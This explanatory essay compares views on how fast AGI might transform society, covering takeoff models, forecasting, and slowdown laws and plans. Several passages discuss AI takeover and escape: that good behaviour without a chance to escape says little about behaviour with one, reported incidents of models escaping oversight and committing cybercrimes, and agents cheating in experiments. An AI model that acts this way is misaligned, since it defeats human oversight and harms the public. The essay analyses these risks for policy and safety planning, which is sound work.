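In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one could act on a company's announcement of AGI. The first nuclear test unmistakably demonstrated a new power, but no comparable test would show that AI had become able to transform an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make society resilient to many kinds of harm over trying to stop powerful AI from spreading.

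Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, count electricity as a normal technology, so they can accept an enormous transformation. They dispute its speed and the idea that crossing a level of ability would set it off. Genewein and colleagues therefore understate the view when they describe it as predicting effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

AI's small effect on the economy so far supports them, as does the gap between what current systems can do and how people use them. EconoTimes reports an estimate by Ben Jones and co-authors that broad adoption of existing AI could double research output in some fields. If so, much of the next change could come from adoption, without new models.

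Their argument is weakest where the developer is also the user. An AI company that finds a better training method can adopt it within days, without waiting for customers or regulators, so slow diffusion elsewhere would not hold back AI research. Software agents may also need less reorganisation than electric motors did, because they can use the computers and programs people already use. Hospitals and courts are more like the factories that had to reorganise to benefit from electric motors.

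### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts studied a different question, whether technologies suddenly leap ahead of their trends. Its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* measured each leap in years of earlier progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new device raised it by 30, the leap equaled 15 years of progress. The researchers found ten events that clearly produced leaps of more than 100 years on at least one measure, and 53 events with smaller or less certain leaps. The ten included the first nuclear weapons and a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

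AI Impacts looked for likely cases, so such leaps are probably even rarer among technologies in general. It found no convincing reason to expect one around AGI. These findings support the view that ability will rise continuously, but they are much weaker evidence that the effects will be gradual, because the study mostly compared technical measures such as speed, size and explosive power with their past trends.

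The ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet when a trend is already exponential. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in five and a half years. A model that achieved that whole increase overnight would still fall short of a ten-year leap. Progress could therefore be far too fast for society to follow without being discontinuous in this sense.

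### One abrupt takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, expects a much sharper break. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares self-improving AI with a nuclear reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and k is the average number of further splits each one causes. One split leads to a chain of about 100 in total if k is 0.99, and about 1,000 if k is 0.999. Once k exceeds 1, the reaction can grow until something stops it. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built up the first reactor layer by layer until k reached 1.0006, and its output then doubled every two minutes.

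Fermi's team made no sudden technical leap during those last layers, so an abrupt takeoff can follow steady progress. In that way, it is more like a phase transition than the change the normal-technology view describes. The disagreement is about what happens next. In Yudkowsky's view, AI could go most of the way from AGI to ASI before society had adapted to the first change, so separate transformations would merge into one. Whether AI research can sustain a similar chain reaction depends on the returns to research and the supply of computing power for experiments.

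Human evolution provides another argument for an abrupt change. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people have built cities and visited the Moon. Paul Christiano replies in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so their poor performance does not show how that ability grows when someone is trying to improve it. AI developers are trying to improve useful skills throughout, so AI is less likely to remain nearly useless for a long time and then improve suddenly.

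### Where the physical analogy fails

Nobody has a pair of quantities for AI as good as temperature and density, which physicists agree how to measure. Effective compute, benchmark scores and error rates could each stand in for temperature, but they do not move together, and loss and capability are an example of this. In place of density, the property that changes in kind, one economist might choose wages and another the size of firms, and these could change years apart.

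AGI itself is a poor marker. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in Scientific American, notes that the term's meaning has drifted since it was used mainly in technical papers. Imas and colleagues address this by defining thresholds such as minimal AGI by how they transform the economy. This gives economists something to look for, but it also makes part of the phase-transition claim true by definition, because if AGI means the level of ability at which the economy changes, the economy must change when AGI arrives. The claim becomes a prediction only if forecasters fix that level in advance.

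Some critics doubt that a single scale of intelligence makes sense. Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?* argues that "intelligence is not a quantity" and that people and machines with different blind spots will do better together than either alone. On that view, an AGI would make people unnecessary only if it outperformed people using AGI. This is a good objection to placing one threshold at human level, but a weaker objection to thresholds for particular jobs, where success rates and costs can be measured.

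The threshold can also move. Water boils at about 70°C on the summit of Everest because the air pressure is lower, and a change in the law or in wages could similarly alter the level of ability at which employers adopt AI. The analogy fails in one respect, because people, unlike water, act before the threshold is reached. Investors buy shares, students change courses and governments pass laws before a capability exists, so some effects of AGI could arrive before AGI does.

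An economy that had rebuilt itself around AI would not return to its old form if the models got slightly worse, whereas water freezes again when it cools. Scientists can also repeat the experiment with water to find the threshold, but nobody can rerun the arrival of AGI to find out where its threshold was.

Even the sharpness of a physical phase transition may not carry over to AGI. Ice has an exact melting point because it contains so many molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵ per kilogram. Very small clusters of molecules melt over a range of temperatures. An economy has millions of firms, but only a handful of companies build the best AI, so one company's decision could advance or delay the transition in a way that no general law would predict.

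### Observations that would separate the views

The rival views predict different combinations of progress and effects.

| View | AI ability | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Rises without a decisive threshold | Spread over decades as organisations adapt |
| One transition, then a plateau | Rises, then levels off | Change steeply once, then spread slowly |
| A series of transitions | Keeps rising past AGI | Change steeply several times, at different levels of ability |
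| One abrupt takeoff | Soars once AI can improve itself | Change almost everywhere within a short period |

Christiano proposed distinguishing a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far above anything the world economy has achieved, so it would be a clear warning that a transformation had begun. A one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would be strong evidence of an abrupt takeoff. However, the test comes late and could miss a takeoff that had begun inside an AI company but had not yet affected world output.

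Telling the normal-technology view apart from a series of transitions requires more detailed data. Researchers could choose several hundred kinds of task and record three things every quarter: how often AI completes the task, the cost per completed task with failures included, and the share of the work employers give to AI. They would have to set the break-even points beforehand. The evidence would favor a series of transitions if most employers switched within a year or two of AI passing those points, because AI's ability would then be limiting the pace of change. If they switched a decade later, after rebuilding their procedures, the limit would be diffusion, as the normal-technology view holds.

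The results may well differ between fields. EconoTimes reports that Jones and co-authors estimate up to a 15-fold rise in research output in computer science and statistics if AI did all the work that needs no physical activity, but only a three- or fourfold rise in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work would remain a bottleneck. A steep change in computer science would be weak evidence that one in chemistry would follow. To support the claim that there is a series of transitions, researchers would need to observe another steep change at a higher level of ability after the first had ended, and show that it was more than the same capability reaching slower industries.

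## Planning for a sequence of changes instead of one shock

Researchers may need years to establish whether AGI brings one steep change or several, and governments and companies have to prepare before then. On the single-shock view, society adapts once, so planners mainly need to know when AGI will arrive. If several changes follow one another, each set of preparations works only until the next change, so how fast institutions can respond matters at least as much as the forecast.

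### When changes arrive faster than institutions adapt

Suppose the first large change arrives in eight years, and three more follow after gaps of four, two and one years. Institutions need three years to adapt to each change, because they have to pass laws, train staff and rewrite procedures.

| Change | Year it arrives | Year institutions finish adapting, if they can handle several changes at once | Year they finish, if they can handle only one at a time |
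|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Second | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Third | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Fourth | 15 | 18 | 21 |

A single-shock plan would seem to work at first, because institutions finish adapting to the first change a year before the second arrives. But the third change arrives while they are still adapting to the second, and the fourth comes a year after the third. If the same officials must handle the changes one at a time, they finish adapting to the fourth six years after it arrives.

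Better forecasts would solve only part of this problem. With two years' warning of each change, institutions could start earlier and spend less time unprepared, but they would still be adapting to the third and fourth changes at the same time. If they could adapt in one year instead of three, none of the work would overlap.

Preparations can also go out of date before anyone uses them. Suppose a law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with about 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not apply to it. Or suppose someone spends three years retraining for a job that AI can do for $1,000 an hour. If costs fall fourfold a year, AI could do it for about $16 an hour by the time they finish.

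MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the US government would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Faster technology does not make people think faster, and many official procedures have fixed delays. For example, the US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may help explain why a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

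### An 18-month delay in a draft law

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the US House of Representatives, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of dangerous models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, they will grow 32-fold in those 18 months. A 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. At METR's slower long-run rate, it would grow about sevenfold, to nearly five weeks of work. Either way, AI systems would be far more capable when enforcement began than when Congress wrote the rules. The 18 months don't include the time Congress needs to pass the bill.

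Congress can be quick at some stages, but later stages take longer. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* reports that another AI bill went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, ending in July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. By early December, the FRONTIER Act had a revised text but was still not law. At METR's faster rate, time horizons would have more than doubled since its introduction.

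Governments can act faster when officials already have the power to act. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force on superintelligence gave developers until 31 December, only a few weeks away, to hire outside safety auditors. Emergency powers could protect the public while slower rules are being written. But if officials halt a model before agreeing on safety standards, they will have no settled basis for deciding when to let it resume.

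### Keeping several forecasts up to date

Genewein and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of forecasts and revising them as new measurements arrive. They also call for continual benchmarking and for institutions that can respond quickly. Forecasters would combine several mathematical models, estimate the uncertainty of each, and identify in advance which measurements would distinguish one future from another.

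Suppose the longest time horizon is now 27 hours, and forecasters consider three futures equally likely. The horizon could double every 3.6 months, double every 196 days, or stop growing. After six months, it would be 86, 51 or 27 hours respectively. METR then measures 70 hours, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the faster doubling rises from a third to about 52 per cent, the probability of the slower doubling rises to 44 per cent, and the probability of a stall falls to 4 per cent.

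One measurement is enough to make a stall look unlikely, but it hardly separates the two growth rates. A second measurement after a year would be much more informative, because the two growth forecasts for that date are 272 and 98 hours. Planners would learn little from averaging the forecasts, since the average for that date is 132 hours, which is not close to any of the three. Genewein and colleagues also say that a mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions when growth is fast.

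They also expect forecasting and benchmarking to become permanent, resource-intensive work for AI companies, research organisations and public bodies. Measurement is relatively cheap and would help whether AI stalls, plateaus or keeps improving. But a government that sees a change coming and then needs three years to act is still late. The proposals cover how to measure AI progress in much more detail than who should have the authority to respond to it.

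Agreeing on a response in advance could shorten the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances might never convince people that something serious was happening. They propose agreeing on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. Companies and governments could also promise to introduce particular safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous ability. Until then, such promises require little beyond designing and running the tests.

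### Anthropic's decision to act on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting a large enough speed-up. In November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The statement was in its amended S-1, a document companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from its current models.

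Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take time to introduce. Suppose they take six months, and the ability they are meant to control doubles every 3.6 months. The ability would grow 3.2-fold in that time. To be ready, a company would have to start work on the safeguards when the ability was less than a third of the dangerous level. If it waited until it observed the dangerous level, it would spend six months unprotected.

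The decision also meant Anthropic did not have to settle how much its existing models had sped up research, which METR thought the company had understated in August. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. A company under commercial pressure could choose a forecast that postponed its obligations, and nobody could prove it wrong until later. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by also counting observed acceleration, but outsiders still need access to the company's data to check that.

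### Preparations for three futures

Planners can choose some of their preparations without knowing which future will arrive. The table compares a stall at human level, a plateau well above it and continued growth. The entries are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these costs and benefits.

| Preparation | Stall at human level | Later plateau | Continued growth | Cost if the forecast is wrong |
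|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular measurement of AI's abilities and use | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off | Low |
| Independent audits and incident reports | Pay off | Pay off | Pay off, if auditors keep up | Low |
| AI tools and training for public officials | Pay off | Pay off | Pay off, with regular updates | Low |
| Income support for people who lose work | Pays off as AI gets cheaper | Pays off | Pays off, perhaps for most workers | Moderate |
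| Retraining for particular jobs | Often pays off | Pays off only for jobs AI still cannot do | Soon goes out of date | High for the workers |
| Detailed rules for one level of AI | Pay off | Need revision until the plateau | Need constant revision | Moderate |
| International agreement to share power and benefits | Matters little | May prevent conflict | May prevent conflict or domination | Low if agreed early |
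| Long international pause | Delays benefits and prevents little | Depends on how dangerous AI would become | Could prevent a permanent loss of control | Very high |

The first three preparations are useful in every future. Income support probably is too, because falling costs would let AI replace more workers even if the best models stopped improving. The value of retraining, detailed rules and a long pause depends much more on the forecast.

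A preparation is worth its cost if the chance of needing it exceeds its cost divided by its benefit. Suppose a $1 billion monitoring programme would prevent $1 trillion of damage if AI kept improving. It would be worthwhile if the chance of continued improvement were above 0.1 per cent. A pause that cost $5 trillion and prevented $50 trillion of damage would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 10 per cent. People who disagree strongly about how likely continued improvement is can therefore agree on the monitoring and still disagree about the pause.

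*The Three AI Pills*, a post by Mowshowitz, reaches a similar conclusion about US policy in August 2026. Mowshowitz argues that people who expect AGI but not superintelligence have enough reason to support almost everything under serious consideration, including more alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), safety tests on models before release, audits, liability rules and preparations for diplomacy. On this view, only measures with serious downsides, such as an international pause, depend on expecting superintelligence. Mowshowitz may be too confident that the other measures have only minor downsides, since liability rules can discourage useful products. But those measures are easier to reverse than many of the harms they are meant to prevent.

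### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the argument that, if superintelligence is coming, people should work only on alignment and leave other problems for it to solve. A badly misaligned superintelligence would take control, and the other problems would no longer matter, while an aligned one could solve them better than people can.

They agree that some work can wait. Someone who spends ten years searching for new drugs by hand may achieve little if AI later repeats the whole search in a week. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, though they want at least some people to develop expertise in it.

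Other problems will arrive before an AI that can solve them. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power, because the same people would control it. AI might also damage public debate before it is able to help govern its effects.

Some opportunities to act will also disappear. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many countries build large drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years with little change. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Political leaders and chief executives often stay in office for years, so whoever holds power just before an intelligence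 explosion may still hold it afterwards.

Countries may also be willing to share power only while they do not know who will win. Suppose a country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so each extra part matters less than the one before. A guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 to it and a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2, so it should accept the guaranteed share. But once it has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and giving away a fifth reduces this to 0.89, so it has a reason to break the agreement.

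That last step is a weakness in the proposal because countries would have to sign the agreement before superintelligence exists and make it binding on a winner who might be able to ignore everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible promises are hard to make and suggest that AI could help, but it would have to do so before either side gained a decisive lead. Countries could start working now on ways to verify each other's AI projects, which would be useful even if they never agreed on how to divide the benefits.

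Early work can also affect how people use superintelligence when it arrives. Governments could change procurement and privacy rules so that officials can consult advanced AI in a crisis. Developers could decide what a system should do if a president orders it to act against the constitution. If they leave such questions to a superintelligence, its answers will depend partly on the character they have already given it.

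### Slowing down on purpose

Governments could also try to lengthen the gaps between changes. A deliberate slowdown is a plateau in which AI stops improving, or improves much more slowly, even though developers could take it further.

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers make all their AI research public so that other countries can see the work and enforce safety rules. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. AI reaches roughly the level of top human experts in the early 2030s, and developers then pause until 2040.

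Plan A is a recommendation, and its authors do not expect governments to follow it. They believe that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of it if the race continues. Even if the companies kept control, a tiny group of people could end up with more power than any government. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

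Four large changes spread evenly over one year would come three months apart. Spreading them over ten years would leave two and a half years between them, which is much better but still too little time for institutions that need three years to adapt. Life under Plan A would also change very fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Institutions would therefore need to adapt faster even with a slowdown.

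How developers use the extra time matters too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, argues that the amount of safety work matters more than the length of the delay. For example, a company that spends 2 per cent of its research effort on safety for ten years does half as much safety work as one that spends 20 per cent for two years, if both put the same total effort into research each year.

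### Laws that limit the pace

The SAFE AI Act could slow development without an international agreement. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI progress and recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

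Officials would need a way to measure the growth they were limiting, and no single measure tracks capability reliably, as Kaplan's objections to a limit based on loss showed. Limits on resources are easier to check but can have less effect than they seem to. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the Plan A author Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of a rule that companies use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and only 20 per cent for research. If a company now uses half for research, the rule would cut its research computing by 60 per cent. But if its total computing power grew 3.75-fold a year, research computing would return to its old level in about eight months and then grow as fast as before.

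A waiting period could have a more lasting effect. In December 2026 California lawmakers received a bill, SB 27, that would combine a cap on research computing with a delay before the largest developers could use a new model to automate their own research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, report in *Analyzing SB 27* that both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. If the waiting period were six months, a model could not help build its successor until six months after its own training finished, however fast research became. The feedback loop could therefore repeat at most twice a year. This would limit recursive self-improvement more directly than a cap on the share of computing power.

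### Competition, lost benefits and broken agreements

Others may overtake a country that slows down alone. Genewein and colleagues note that worldwide regulation has been rare and that military and economic competition favours countries that adopt powerful technology. For this reason, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, calls a joint regulatory system with China the plan's linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

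Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Rodriguez and Cox report his argument that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This could work for a while. Suppose the United States stops completely when China is nine months behind, and China, without American advances to copy, progresses at half the previous American pace. China would catch up in 18 months. It could then take the lead, so the United States would have to reach an agreement within those 18 months or resume development.

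A slowdown also delays AI's benefits. Genewein and colleagues mention advances in medicine, climate science and economic productivity, and note that some people think losing these could destabilise society. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that AI could help with falling birth rates and weak productivity growth, and that slowing down would mean giving up the best solution to these problems.

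The disagreement depends largely on how much a delay would reduce the risk of AI killing everyone, as a rough calculation shows. If faster AI progress would save a million lives a year, a ten-year delay would lead to ten million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is real but very unlikely could still reject the delay. Plan A would sacrifice less than a complete halt, because people could keep using systems at the level of top human experts. But if AI would have stalled at that level anyway, the effort of enforcing the plan would have achieved little. Another reader who commented on Astral Codex Ten wanted more attention given to a world in which recursive self-improvement stalls or slows down.

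Even a successful agreement might not last. A reply in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the plan expects its treaty to fall apart eventually. By then, breaking it could be very dangerous. If computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, the same budget buys 7.6 times as much after five years, so a country that left the agreement could make several years of progress very quickly. Plan A tries to discourage this with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. That might work between two governments, but it would be less effective against a secret project whose computers nobody could find.

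Open research creates a similar difficulty. It lets countries check each other's work and makes it harder for one company to gain control, but it also gives a secret project most of the methods it needs. Another participant in the same discussion argued for restricting the spread of AI research because this would drastically slow progress. Restrictions would make secret projects harder, but the public and rival governments would also know less about what the leading developers were doing.

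MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner could lengthen it. Suppose software can improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before reaching its limit. If people complete four of those doublings before AI takes over the research, the remaining six can improve software only 64-fold. The fastest part would be smaller, and advanced AI would be available to give advice earlier. But starting sooner also leaves less time to prepare for the first change. It would backfire if the limit were much further away than people thought, because almost all of the explosion would still lie ahead.

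### When a sequence becomes one shock

Without a slowdown, the gaps between changes might become too short for institutions to adapt. If each gap in the earlier example is still half as long as the last, all the remaining changes will arrive within a year of the fourth. Institutions that need three years to adapt would face them as a single shock.

The feedback loop in AI research could produce gaps that short. In the earlier example, r is 1.2 and software quality first doubles in six months. If every three doublings bring another large change, the first arrives after 16 months, the second 11 months later and the third eight months after that. All three would arrive in just under three years, before most institutions had adapted to the first.

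Whether people experience a sequence of changes or one shock therefore depends on how quickly their institutions can adapt, as well as on AI. A software company that can change its procedures in a month could treat these as three separate events, but a school system that needs ten years to replace its curriculum could not. Planning for a sequence is still useful when the gaps are short, but planners would have to finish more of the work before the first change. They would also need general preparations, such as emergency powers and trained staff, because they would not have time to design a new response to each change.

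### If there is only one attempt

Planning for a sequence also assumes that people survive each change and can correct their mistakes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this assumption fails for superintelligence. Developers can test their safety methods on systems too weak to take control, but the methods then have to work on a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, nobody can try again. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

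On this argument, a long series of earlier changes does not help much if the decisive one is different. An AI system's good behavior when it has no chance of escaping is little evidence of what it would do if it could escape. AI Futures Project shares the fear that people will lose control, but Plan A relies on developers learning to align stronger systems given enough time.

Those who expect gradual progress reply that weaker systems will reveal many of the same problems while people can still fix them. In an interview reported by Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis called AI agents a "practice run" for AGI but warned that society had only a few years left to prepare. Some evidence supports this view. In experiments, agents have cheated and spread the habit to other agents, and researchers can study these failures without risking a catastrophe.

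Warnings can also change policy. In September 2026 a coalition of organisations called for binding safety standards and independent tests in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. It also complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. By early December, none of the three main bills on advanced AI had become law. People can therefore learn from a warning and still fail to act on it before the next change.

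MacAskill and Moorhouse instead reject the idea that everything depends on whether AI takes control. Society could keep control of AI and still end up with a dictatorship, a war fought with new weapons or unjust laws for digital minds. These dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment on the first attempt. But this does not rebut Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about alignment itself. Society might also get only one attempt at avoiding some of the other dangers, since a dictatorship with an automated army could be as hard to reverse as an AI takeover.

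A sequence of changes could increase the total risk, because each change is another opportunity for an irreversible mistake. Suppose there are four changes, and the first carries a 5 per cent risk of such a mistake. If the risk stays the same each time, the chance of getting through all four without one is 81 per cent. If people learn enough to halve the risk each time, the chance is 91 per cent. If the danger grows faster than they learn, so that the risk doubles each time, the chance is 41 per cent.

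Researchers could look for early evidence about which case is more likely by applying safety methods developed for one generation of models, unchanged, to the next. If the methods usually worked the first time, there would be more reason to trust gradual learning. If they usually needed repairs after something had gone wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be much stronger. Repeated success would not prove that the methods would work on the first system able to take control, but it would be better evidence than success with methods that developers had already adjusted to suit each generation.
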